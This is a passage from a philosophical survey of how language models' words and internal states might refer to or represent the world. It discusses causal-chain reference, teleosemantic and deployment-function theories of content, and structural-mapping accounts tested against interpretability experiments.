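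Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model has nothing comparable. Its tokens are often fragments with no meaning of their own. It encodes "bat" as the same vector in either sense. Its training only teaches it to predict tokens, and the same kind of network could have learned to predict sequences of amino acids instead. When readers find its answers meaningful, they are in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, as they might with the ants' trail. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning".

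These reasons are too weak to support the argument. Single letters also mean nothing by themselves, yet typesetters used to assemble meaningful books from them. The vector for "bat" is the same in every sentence when it enters the model, but attention then changes it to reflect the words around it, so later layers can treat the animal and the cricket bat differently. This is fairly close to what Sita is supposed to have. One can still deny that either of the model's states is a concept of a bat, but that requires a theory of content for internal states, which facts about tokens do not provide.

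Hattiangadi and Schoubye also concede that if Sita merely overhears the remark and reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, her "bat" means whatever the first speaker meant, even if she does not know which kind of bat that was. They consider this kind of borrowing rare among people, but models could use words this way all the time. They would answer that Sita at least intends to defer to the speaker.

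### Design, repetition and convention

Koch accepts that models have no intentions and asks what Kripke's condition is meant to achieve. People mostly use familiar names automatically, so he thinks a name keeps its reference as long as the speaker does not intend to change it. Something must ensure continuity with earlier use only when a speaker first picks up a name. An intention ensures this in people, and developers ensure it in models by designing them to use words as the training text does.

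Mitchell Green objects that models do not use words exactly as people do. For instance, they cannot look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that a model only has to continue people's practice of using a name, and Kripke's main point was that speakers can do this without being able to recognize the thing named.

However, Koch goes too far in claiming that models are built so that cases like the aardvark cannot occur. If a user asks a chatbot to name a pet aardvark, it may well choose "Napoleon" and then use that name to refer to the aardvark. People give old names to new pets, and a model that follows their practice will do so too. Its design therefore cannot guarantee that "Napoleon" always refers to the emperor. Something else, presumably the conversation, must determine which Napoleon a sentence is about.

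Pepp (2025) argues in *Reference without intentions in large language models* that reference doesn't require an intention, because repeating a name that already refers is enough. This works well for a tape recording, but it is harder to say what makes a model's output a repetition of one name rather than another with the same spelling. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this difficulty against Cappelen and Dever. If the main source of a model's information about the name "Muhammad" is a famous boxer, then a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. A defender of repetition can fairly reply that the model took the name from this customer's file, and would have output a different name if the file had contained one. This reply is less convincing when a model mixes up what it has learned about two people with the same name. There may then be no fact about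 which of them it refers to, but the same problem arises when people confuse two namesakes.

Emma Borg's reply relies on the community instead. As Grindrod reports it, speakers' intentions may be needed to set up a linguistic convention, but that does not mean later speakers need such intentions to conform to it. For example, a station computer that assembles announcements from recorded words might announce that the train to Warsaw will leave from platform 3. Nobody had that sentence in mind, yet it is about Warsaw, and it is false if the train leaves from platform 5.

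Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the railway's staff intended the computer's announcements to be in their language, but a chatbot's developers have the same general intention. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also allows that a model's outputs have meaning and truth-value, while denying that its uses of names are links in human chains of communication. A general intention cannot settle whether a particular "bat" is an animal, so the surrounding words must do so. In Sita's case, those words are only evidence of what she meant. But there may be nothing that anyone meant by the particular words of an announcement or a model's answer. It is then more reasonable to say that convention and context fix the meaning of those words than that they have none. For this reason, Borg's reply is the most convincing of the three.

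### An internalist rejoinder

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the externalist account for people as well as for models. They belong to a tradition, associated with Noam Chomsky, in which words are instructions to other systems in the mind, and referring is, strictly speaking, something people do rather than a property of words. People understand one another because their individual languages overlap, and no chain has to connect their words to things. On this view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, and readers take the message to be about Peano because of what happens in their own minds.

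Their most useful point is that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss names and words for natural kinds, but many words are unlike these. "Democracy" does not go back to an object that somebody once named. "Here" has no fixed referent to pass on because its referent depends on where the speaker is, and it is unclear where a language model is. Such words limit the scope of the externalist argument, though it still covers "Warsaw".

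Baggio and Murphy also ask whether it would be philosophically interesting if a model learned to write fluently from pictures of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, and they think the answer is obvious. But an externalist can agree that this model's words would not refer, because nobody used the sentences it learned from. If a second model learned from identical sentences that people wrote, the two would differ only in the history of their data, so anyone who thinks that only the second model's words refer is an externalist.

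They still want to be able to call a model's biography of Peano false, so they suggest that the text can be about Peano even though neither the model nor its words refer to him. This seems to leave little in dispute, because if a sentence is about Peano, and is false because of where he taught, it already has most of what externalists wanted from reference.

### Libraries and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop Alison Gopnik's suggestion that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people have produced. In the version they call "bibliotechnism", models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and their words have only derivative meaning. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare has this kind of meaning, even if the wind blew the page into a faulty copier.

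Models also write new sentences, which a copier does not. To explain how these could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. One copies single words at random from its training text. Each word refers, but if the output happened to be "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words would be in that order only by chance. Another program takes a real sentence and replaces the name. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They argue that language models preserve a more demanding property, intelligibility, which a string has if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. As a rough test, a model's output should be intelligible if its training text was, and unintelligible if it was not.

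Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistics. If people had written the same strings in a language, English\*, in which they meant different things, training would have produced the same model. This is true, but it does not count against inherited reference. A person on Twin Earth may be just like one on Earth, apart from the water in their bodies, yet the two use "water" to refer to different liquids. Likewise, a model trained on English\* would produce sentences of English\*.

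Lederman and Mahowald then raise what they call the novel reference problem against their own view. Models can invent names for things they have just made. Suppose a user asks for a castle drawn in text characters. The model draws one with two towers, then writes that it will call the left one Orrinel and that Orrinel is the taller of the two. This remark about height seems to be true or false of a particular tower. But nobody in the training text used "Orrinel" for that tower, so the model cannot have inherited the reference.

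Neither design nor repetition solves this problem. Repetition can't explain why the first "Orrinel" refers to anything, because the first use repeats nothing. The model's design may explain why the second "Orrinel" continues the use of the first, but not why the first refers to anything. Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a name through a description, and "the left tower" is a description made of words with inherited meanings. But introducing a name seems to take a decision, and his argument shows only that design can replace an intention to keep using a name as before.

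Borg's appeal to convention does better. English has a convention for introducing names, and if a speaker can follow conventions without intentions, the model's announcement could create a name just as a person's would. If a telescope automatically labels each new asteroid it detects, the label refers to the asteroid before anyone has looked at the data, because astronomers agreed beforehand that it would. A user who asks a model to name the towers has agreed to something similar. If the model names them unasked, there is no such agreement, and it is less clear that the name refers before the user starts using it, perhaps by asking for a shorter Orrinel.

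The case also requires changes to the other theories. Grindrod holds that models are only consumers of names, but the tower consists of characters in the model's own output, so the model has as much contact with it as anyone. On Millikan's theory, the new name has no history of use, but the practice of naming has one. Her theory can probably accommodate the name, because a bee's dance can indicate a place no bee has indicated before. Cappelen and Dever would have to count information from the conversation as well as from training. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the remark about Orrinel has no meaning until a reader pretends that it has one.

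Lederman and Mahowald point out that there would be no problem if models had intentions, as they might according to interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever attitudes explain its behaviour well. The appeal to convention avoids attributing intentions to models, but it changes the library view. Unlike a library, which does not name anything, the model would inherit a way of making new names refer as well as the reference of old ones.

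### Reference without a correspondence theory

The externalist account of reference doesn't require a correspondence theory of meaning. Externalists only need to claim that "Warsaw" refers to a city and that the word's history explains why, not that this reference gives the word its meaning. Some words, such as "hello", have a meaning but refer to nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen say that nearly everyone thinks meaning requires reference, but their argument about "Peano" works without this assumption.

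A pragmatist can accept the chain as well. People who pick up a name from others use it correctly only if they use it for the same thing, and pragmatists say that norms of this kind give words their meaning. Brandom treats the chain as a series of expressions, each of which refers back to an earlier one, as pronouns do. Externalists and pragmatists still disagree about whether the causal history explains the norm or the norm explains why that history matters, but on either view a model's "Warsaw" can refer to Warsaw.

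### The chain and the Warsaw state

The chain consists of uses of a word, so it shows little about a model's internal states. For example, when the model in Merullo and colleagues' experiment answered "Vienna" for Armenia, the word referred to Vienna and the answer was wrong, but it doesn't follow that the inserted vector was about Vienna.

Applying the causal theory directly to the states doesn't determine what they represent. The city of Warsaw is among the causes of the Warsaw state, since it helped cause the text that shaped the weights producing that state. But the word "Warsaw", the people who wrote it and the training procedure are also among the causes, and as Hattiangadi and Schoubye say, not every effect represents its cause. People's practice of using the word for the city singles out the city from the word's other causes. Nobody uses the Warsaw state that way, so something else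 would have to single out its content.

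## Content fixed by training history or by purpose

A frog's brain states also have many causes, and nobody uses them to talk about flies. Teleosemantics is the best-known attempt to explain how such a state can still represent a fly. Its defenders single out one of the state's causes by asking what the state is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a representation's content depends at least partly on functions of the kind biologists study, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. A language model's states might get their functions from training, or from the purposes of the people who use the model.

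### The frog and the fly

When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, certain cells in the frog's retina fire and its tongue strikes. The same cells fire at a passing shadow or an airgun pellet. If their firing represented whatever causes it, it would represent a fly or a shadow or a pellet, and the frog could never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates it with a horse that sets off someone's "dog" state in poor light. A theory of content has to explain why that state represents dogs rather than dogs or badly lit horses.

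On the teleosemantic answer, a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about, and its history determines that function. Frogs whose cells fired at flies ate better than frogs whose cells fired mostly at shadows. Today's frogs have these cells because the firing carried information about flies in their ancestors, so carrying that information is the cells' function. Similarly, a heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. When a pellet sets off the cells, they fail in their function and the frog misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

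Some versions give more weight to whatever uses the state. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* describes vervet monkeys, which run up trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call represents the circumstance in which the hearers' response would help them survive: a leopard, an eagle or a snake.

These theories do not always settle what a state represents. A frog's food was nearly always small, dark and moving, so the same history of selection is consistent with the cells tracking flies, tracking food or tracking small dark moving things. Philosophers still disagree about which of these the frog represents. Language models raise a similar difficulty, because facts about Warsaw and sentences about Warsaw go together in nearly all the text they learn from.

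Language models did not evolve by natural selection, but many teleosemanticists, including Nicholas Shea, also allow functions to come from learning, provided that feedback stabilizes a state because that state contributes to success.

### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière use this theory to argue that some of a language model's internal states are about the world, whatever meaning people project onto them. They begin by separating five things that researchers call "grounding". Taking the word "dog" as the example:

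- Referential grounding connects a representation to actual dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they make sure they are using "dog" in the same way.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts about dogs.

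They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's original question, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another or assume that something already has content. The same objection applies to Harnad's own remedy. If a mental image of a dog is a representation, tying the word "dog" to it does not explain what makes the image about dogs.

Referential grounding has two conditions. The information condition requires a state to vary reliably with something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain. Tree rings meet this condition for the age of a tree without representing it, so the condition is not enough for representation. The selection condition requires that evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information and the system used it.

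Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree here with Gubelmann, who holds that the grounding problem disappears once we reject the correspondence theory of meaning. They think a grounding question about internal states remains whatever the right theory of public meaning is. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges, although no community has norms for using those cells and the cells themselves understand nothing. In their view, a model's states could represent things in the same way, without the model having a mind.

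### How training could give a state its function

The information condition is the easier of the two to meet, because the chain of speakers and writers connecting Warsaw to a model's word for it also carries information about the city. Most people know of enriched uranium only through such a chain, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as another link in such chains, though they grant that a model, unlike a person, depends entirely on these chains.

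The selection condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token seems to give a state only the function of helping to predict words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this a proximate function and look for an ultimate function that prediction might serve.

Their main argument concerns post-training. In a simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimization then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Training keeps or strengthens states that carry information about the facts because they help produce the preferred answers. Success now depends on how the world is, which also makes error possible. If the model names Kraków as Poland's capital, a state that should have carried information about the capital has failed to do so. Developers also train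 models to be helpful, which depends on the world too, since instructions for mending a bicycle are helpful only if they work.

Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure could determine whether a model has content, when pretraining produces most of the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and ability are separate. Simple animals have states with content, and a very capable system might have none.

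This is a fair reply, but the argument still does not cover the original Warsaw state. Merullo and colleagues found that state in GPT2-Medium, which had only pretraining. In a chatbot, a similar state would probably exist before post-training began. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that such states persist through post-training because they carry useful information, which is an empirical claim about each state. If the judges never saw a question about capitals, the Warsaw state may have survived only because nothing disturbed it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this kind of restriction, since they limit the argument to subjects on which training rewarded accuracy.

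They argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can predict text with fewer parameters by tracking the situation behind it than by memorizing sentences. Training to predict text therefore favours states that track situations. Their best evidence is that small models trained on records of board games develop states that track the position on the board. They expect the argument to work only in limited domains, because ordinary text can continue in many ways whatever the facts are, whereas the rules of a game determine which moves are legal. There is little pressure to do more than memorize capitals, even though the word after "The capital of Poland is" usually depends on a single stable fact, because memorizing about two hundred pairs of names also takes few parameters.

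They also suggest that a prompt can set a task about the world. If a user gives a few examples matching colour words with amounts of red, green and blue light, the model may settle into states that suit this task without any change to its weights.

In this theory, two identical models can differ in content because they have different histories. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a person, with no past. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly imagine an untrained model whose random initial weights happen to match those of a trained chatbot. It would give the same answers, but its states would represent nothing, because no training had made some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even brief training would begin to give its states content. Researchers therefore could not determine a model's contents from its weights and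 activations alone.

### Images, bodies and robots

It also follows that a text-only model can represent the world if it has the right training, and that neither images nor a body is enough by itself. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training gives its states any function beyond matching. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps for the robot to carry out. The results of the robot's actions never change the language model, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states represent.

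Their claim about CLIP is hard to reconcile with their argument from pretraining. If tracking the board is the most efficient way to predict moves, then tracking dogs and beaches may be the most efficient way to match photographs with captions like "a dog on a beach".

They view robots more favourably when developers train a model on perception and action together. Their 2026 examples are Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which learn from images, language, the robot's readings of its own position and records of its movements. At least some internal states in these models persist because they help choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world. A state that guides a gripper towards a cup fails if the cup is somewhere else, whatever anyone believes about it. Such a state is more like the frog's than any state in a chatbot is. But if the model is trained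 only to imitate recorded movements, it succeeds by matching the recording, and it is again unclear whether its states are about cups or about what people did.

### Facts or human beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the teleosemantic standard to language models and reaches a different conclusion. It argues that after pretraining, a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs.

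Whenever the judges' beliefs differ from the facts, training rewards answers that match the beliefs. If most judges think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will reward "Sydney". If they correctly think it is Canberra, but Australia then moves its capital without their knowing, training will keep rewarding "Canberra".

A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière might reply that, by this reasoning, the frog represents only light, since its cells follow the pattern of light whenever it differs from what is really there. Few teleosemanticists accept that conclusion. But the cases differ, because a pellet that looks exactly like a fly does not feed the frog, so selection depends on the fly itself, whereas an answer that wrongly looks true to the judges earns the same reward as a true one.

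The objection is weaker where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, developers train models to program by running the models' code and rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. A program that crashes fails the test even if every judge would have approved it. For questions about capitals, the only check is an answer key that somebody wrote. A defender could point out that the developers wanted true answers and used the judges only to get them. This reply is sensible, but it appeals to the developers' purposes as well as to what training selected.

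*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a model could understand things about the world without having states directed at it. If so, the objection weakens claims about what models' states represent more than claims about what models can do.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a model's connection to the world comes from the people who rate its answers. A frog both represents the fly and goes hungry without it, whereas with a chatbot the raters have the contact with the world and the model undergoes the selection. Cojocariu adds that the frog's cells stop firing when the fly is gone, but a model's states vary only with text. He imagines settlers on Mars with a model trained on Earth. They soon use "outside" differently, because outside is now a lethal near-vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone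 trains it on text from Mars.

Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars. Such a map still represents Earth, so the comparison doesn't show that the model's states lack content. A teleosemanticist would expect those states to keep their old contents for a while, just as a frog in a laboratory still represents flies when it snaps at pellets.

The charge that a model's content is borrowed is more serious. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that people borrow content too, as the uranium example shows, and that their states still have content. But a person who learns about uranium from others already has many states that got their content more directly, while a text-only model has none. Cojocariu himself thinks that grounding requires an organism's experience of things that matter to it. That would rule out any explanation based only on information and function, however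 well a model met the two conditions.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics presupposes part of what it needs to explain, because selection can give a state content only if other parts of the system already use that state as a guide. Wu accepts that the theory can explain what an existing representation is about, but denies that it can explain how a system first came to have representations. A teleosemanticist can reply that the use of a state as a guide may start out very simple. For example, a tongue may strike when certain cells fire. We can describe this without mentioning what the cells represent, and selection can then improve the cells and the tongue together. Wu would say that the tongue's response does not yet use the cells' state for what it is about, while a teleosemanticist thinks that it comes to do so given enough selection.

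Wu's point means that researchers cannot conclude that a particular state in a language model meets the use condition just because training rewarded true answers. They have to test separately whether later layers rely on the information in that state.

### Functions that come from use

Another way to give internal states functions is to appeal openly to people's purposes. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference, argues that AI systems are artifacts, so their functions can come from the people who design, deploy and use them. ("Etiological" functions are those that depend on causal history.) It defines "deployment functions" at two levels:

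- A system has the deployment function of doing *G* if people design, deploy or use it to do *G*.
- A component has the deployment function of doing *F* if it contributes to the system's doing *G* by doing *F*.

One difficulty is that developers do not know what most parts of a neural network do, so they can hardly intend those parts to do it. The paper responds with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea. Forming plates was the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do so. In the same way, people who use a chatbot to answer factual questions can give its internal states functions without knowing that the states exist.

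On this account, the Warsaw state could have the function of carrying information about Poland's capital even if post-training never affected it. The untrained duplicate would acquire contents as soon as somebody used it to answer questions. The paper's main argument is that these functions suit the aims of interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally. Researchers mostly want to predict and correct failures in a model as people now use it, and that use may differ from what training rewarded.

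If a state's deployment function fixes its content, that content still depends on people's purposes. Nobody has to interpret the Warsaw state for it to have a deployment function, but its content could change if those purposes did. Suppose one person uses a chatbot to check facts while another uses it to write a novel in which Kraków is the capital of Poland. The same internal state might then have different contents in the two conversations. This may be acceptable for a tool, since a brick can be a doorstop in one house and part of a wall in another, but it is a less natural account of representation in a frog.

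### When history and purpose disagree

Suppose a publisher trains a model to predict what ten-year-olds will write in geography tests, so that teachers can prepare for common mistakes. Most pupils give "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and training strengthens an internal state that leads the model to answer "Sydney". Pupils get most other capitals right, so a second company buys the model and puts it, unchanged, into a reference app. When a user asks the app for the capital of Australia, the same state becomes active and the app answers "Sydney".

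The two theories differ on whether anything inside the model has gone wrong. If training history determines the state's function, that function is to carry information about pupils' answers, and the state is correct because most pupils would write "Sydney". But if the app's purpose determines its function, the state should carry information about capitals, so it misrepresents Sydney as the capital.

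Experiments on the model cannot settle this. They could show that the state follows pupils' answers when those answers differ from the facts. But the sale changed neither the weights nor the effect of any possible intervention, although the second theory implies that the content changed.

The choice depends on what attributing content should explain. Training history does better if the aim is to explain why the state exists and where the model will make mistakes. Knowing that the state tracks pupils' answers lets us expect "Istanbul" for Turkey and "Rio de Janeiro" for Brazil, which we couldn't expect from knowing only that the app should give capitals. An abstract in the European Congress of Analytic Philosophy's *ECAP12* (2026) similarly lists a link to a thing's existence as one hallmark of a proper function. The app's purpose has no such link, because the state existed before the app.

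If the purpose of attributing content is instead to identify when the system is failing its users, then the app's purpose is the right standard. But users can call the app's answer false without attributing false content to a state inside it. The deployment account may not support attributing false content to that state either. The Roman minerals had the function of forming plates because that was how they helped. This state helps the app by tracking pupils' answers, which are usually right, so if the definition is read literally, tracking those answers is its function. The account would then give the state the same content as training history does. To avoid this, defenders of the account would have to explain why the state's contribution counts as carrying information about capitals.

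Training history is therefore the better explanation of what the state represents in this case. The argument for purpose is stronger when the history supplies no relevant function, which may be true of a state that pretraining produced and post-training did not change.

### Old theories or new ones

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, also a 2026 conference paper, considers whether philosophers should apply biological theories of content to AI unchanged, adjust them, or build substantially different ones. It finds little promise in applying them unchanged. Most current AI systems are disembodied software and have no direct causal contact with the things they would represent. They also have not undergone natural selection, and it is unclear whether their training counts as the right kind of learning.

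Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is in effect an adjusted theory that replaces direct contact with indirect information, and evolution with training. Anyone who takes this approach has to show that facts about the world, and not only people's representations of them, explain what training selected. If nobody can show this, a model's states represent at most how certain groups of people represent the world. The Sydney example suggests that post-training on human judgements is not enough for facts like the name of a capital.

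A new theory that also relies on information and selection may be just an adjusted version of the old one. If it relies on something entirely different, researchers may lose their justification for studying AI models with the methods of cognitive science. A theory based on deployment functions falls between these, since it still makes content depend on function but gives function a different source.

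Coelho Mollo and Millière now take the possibility of a new theory seriously, partly because a model's contents might not match human concepts. They think any good theory should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the vehicles that carry content and help predict the effects of interventions. It would also have to cover systems that combine a language model with search tools, external memory and other programs. They suggest that the components of such a system might get their contents in different ways. For instance, if the system looks up the capital of Poland in an online encyclopedia, the language model may only have to copy "Warsaw" from the page. The model's internal state could then have the function of carrying information about the page, while the whole system has the function of answering a question about Poland.

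## Content from internal structure that matches the world

Structural theories of content start from a whole set of states, whereas teleosemantics assigns content to one state at a time. On a structural theory, the set represents a domain when relations among the states mirror relations among things in the domain and the system exploits the match. A street map represents in roughly this way. Its lines do not react to the streets, but a traveller can use them to tell which streets meet. The approach is attractive for language models because a system that has received only text might still have states whose arrangement matches the world's. Anders Søgaard has used it to answer the octopus argument.

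### A map of three cities

Mathematicians have an exact notion of mirroring. Let *D* be a set of things with a relation *R* among them, and *V* a set of vehicles with a relation *S*. A function *f* that gives each thing in *D* a vehicle in *V* is a homomorphism if it carries *R* over into *S*:

- if *R*(*x*, *y*), then *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)), for every *x* and *y* in *D*.

An isomorphism is stricter. It pairs every vehicle with exactly one thing, and the rule also holds in reverse, from *S* to *R*.

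Gdańsk, Warsaw and Kraków lie in that order from north to south. Let *R* be the relation "is at least as far north as" between cities. The vehicles are positions on a strip of paper, and *S* is the relation "is at least as high as" between those positions. The table shows three ways to place the cities on the strip.

| City | Full map | Coarse map | Scrambled map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk | top | top | middle |
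| Warsaw | middle | bottom | bottom |
| Kraków | bottom | bottom | top |

The full map is an isomorphism. The coarse map has only two positions, so it cannot show that Warsaw is further north than Kraków. It is still a homomorphism, because it never puts a city below one that is further south. The scrambled map is not a homomorphism for these relations, since it puts Kraków at the top.

### Place cells

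The standard biological example is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mostly when an animal is in one particular place. According to Williams, cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other and so fire together. Joint firing among cells therefore corresponds to nearness among places. The relation among the cells need not be spatial, and neighboring cells in the brain often represent places far apart.

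Several models of route-finding suggest how a rat might use this match. In these models, activity spreads through the network along the strong connections and picks out the shortest route to a goal while the rat is not moving along that route. If the models are right, the rat uses relations among its cells to work out relations among places it is not in. The frog's fly-detecting cells do nothing comparable, since they fire only when something crosses the frog's field of view.

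### Why a match is not enough

The scrambled map becomes an isomorphism if we replace "is at least as high as" with a made-up relation, "outranks". Under this relation, the middle position outranks the bottom and the top, the bottom outranks the top, and each position outranks itself. Gdańsk's position then outranks Warsaw's, and Warsaw's outranks Kraków's, which matches the order of the cities from north to south. The mathematician Max Newman raised this difficulty in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had held that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection with enough members has any structure we choose, because we can always define relations that produce it. Under a theory of content that required only matching structure, almost anything would represent almost anything else.

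One remedy that helps a good deal is to allow only relations that nobody made up for the purpose, such as height, or the distance between two activation vectors. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) survey structural matches between different kinds of system in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. In one experiment, Schnaus and colleagues paired ten categories in a vision model with the same ten in a language model, using only the similarities within each model. In the best case, the closest structural match among the 3,628,800 possible pairings was correct for all ten categories. Made-up relations could not have produced this result, because they would fit every pairing equally well.

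But even relations that nobody made up match too many things. The three positions on the full map match the order of the cities, and also the order of any three sisters by age. Ramidi and Scharp's survey includes matches between language models and brain recordings, and between smells and the molecules that cause them. Nobody concludes from the first match that a language model represents a brain. Something has to determine which match matters, and structural theorists mostly agree that exploitation does this.

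### The two parts of exploitation

Williams, drawing on Nicholas Shea, divides exploitation into causal sensitivity and success relevance.

Causal sensitivity requires later processing to respond to the relation among the states. Shea's example of a relation that fails this test is difference in colour between neurons. Neurons might vary slightly in shade, and the shades might happen to correspond to something in a person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain reacts to the differences.

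Success relevance requires the match to explain why the system does well at its task. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids would not help explain how it catches flies. Success depends on the task, which Williams determines from the system's training history, much as a teleosemanticist would. For a language model, success also depends on whether the standard is the facts or the text, which could differ if Poland moved its capital.

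### Adding and subtracting words

Most of the evidence on causal sensitivity comes from a discovery about simpler systems that give each word a single vector. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that Paris − France + Italy = Rome, at least approximately. In other words, a capital's vector is roughly its country's vector plus a fixed step *v*:

- vector(capital) ≈ vector(country) + *v*.

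If adding the same *v* to any country's vector leads to its capital, the vectors mirror the relation between countries and capitals. But the early results looked better than they were. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) points out that the sum often lands closest to one of the words that went into it. The right answer then comes first only because researchers exclude those words.

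Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, left those words in when they tested Llama-2-7b. Sums like Athens − Greece + China gave the right word 47% of the time with the model's raw internal states. Accuracy rose to 80% when they first passed the states through the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. The match is therefore fairly good in the information that those heads pass on. But Feucht and colleagues did the sums themselves, so their result does not show that the model does this arithmetic.

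Merullo and colleagues came closer to showing this, because they inserted a vector that the model itself had added to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The same vector turned other country names into capitals across many prompts, although it often had no effect. A corresponding vector for capitalizing words was more reliable, with no real effect in only 4% of cases. Adding the same vector to different starting points gives different end points, so this mechanism suits only one-to-one relations. Merullo and colleagues found it only for such relations.

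Williams treats this as suggestive evidence. He speculates that the model might measure the step from "France" to "Paris" in the prompt and then take the same step from "Poland". That would clearly be sensitivity to a relation between states. The experiment doesn't show that the model does this, because the vector came from feed-forward networks, which work on one token's vector at a time. These networks could have learned the step in training and could add it without comparing states.

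More recent interventions have much the same limitation. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) looked for the directions in activation space along which simple sums best predicted the answer. Disturbing the final token's state along three of these directions changed the answers to questions about capitals in 72 to 100% of trials, depending on the model. An equally large disturbance along the three least predictive directions changed them in 0 to 25%. The models clearly depend on the part of the space where the sums work, but they might not use the sums.

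In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape formed by a set of internal states matters to a model's answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average states for the seven answers lay around a loop in the order of the days. They then replaced the model's state with a series of points between the states for two days. When the points followed the loop, the most likely answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Taking a straight line across the loop instead made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

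The order of the days in activation space therefore affects the output, unlike the shades of neurons. But Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only one state at a time, so they showed only that later layers respond to a state's position. A strict structural theorist will also want evidence that later layers respond to how two states are positioned relative to each other.

### What attention adds

Attention can supply that response, as Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues. To decide how much information to move from one token to another, an attention head computes a score from both tokens' vectors:

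- score = (*W*<sub>Q</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>) · (*W*<sub>K</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>).

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> and *x*<sub>j</sub> are the two vectors, and *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub> are tables of weights learned in training. The dot means multiplying the two results entry by entry and adding the products. The score depends on how the vectors are related, so the model can use information that neither contains alone. In Mallory's view, older recurrent networks lack this operation because they compress all their earlier input into one vector.

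*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a model breaks text into lines of a fixed width, which requires an estimate of how many characters will still fit. Some of the model's states carry information about the line width and others about the number of characters so far, and several attention heads compare the two. Each head responds most strongly at a different number of remaining characters, so together they cover the range. This is good evidence that the model is sensitive to a relation between its states. But that relation corresponds to a fact about the text on the page, so the case isn't evidence about whether models represent cities.

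Mallory's point is also limited because, although attention lets a model use relations between its states, researchers still have to find out which relations it uses. A head compares vectors only after its own weights have transformed them, so two states that look similar to a researcher may not be similar in any head's comparison.

### Analogue or structural

Mallory uses the same point to distinguish two formats of representation, analogue and structural. In an analogue format, the vehicles are ordered like the things they represent, as the heights of a thermometer's column are ordered like temperatures. This ordering is useful even if nothing compares the vehicles, because a small error in the height causes only a small error in the temperature represented. For Mallory, a representation is structural only if some operation uses relations between the vehicles to compute relations between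 their contents. Some vehicles have neither format. For example, a model's vocabulary might list "Warsaw" as number 500 and "cheese" as number 501, but the closeness of the numbers would not represent anything.

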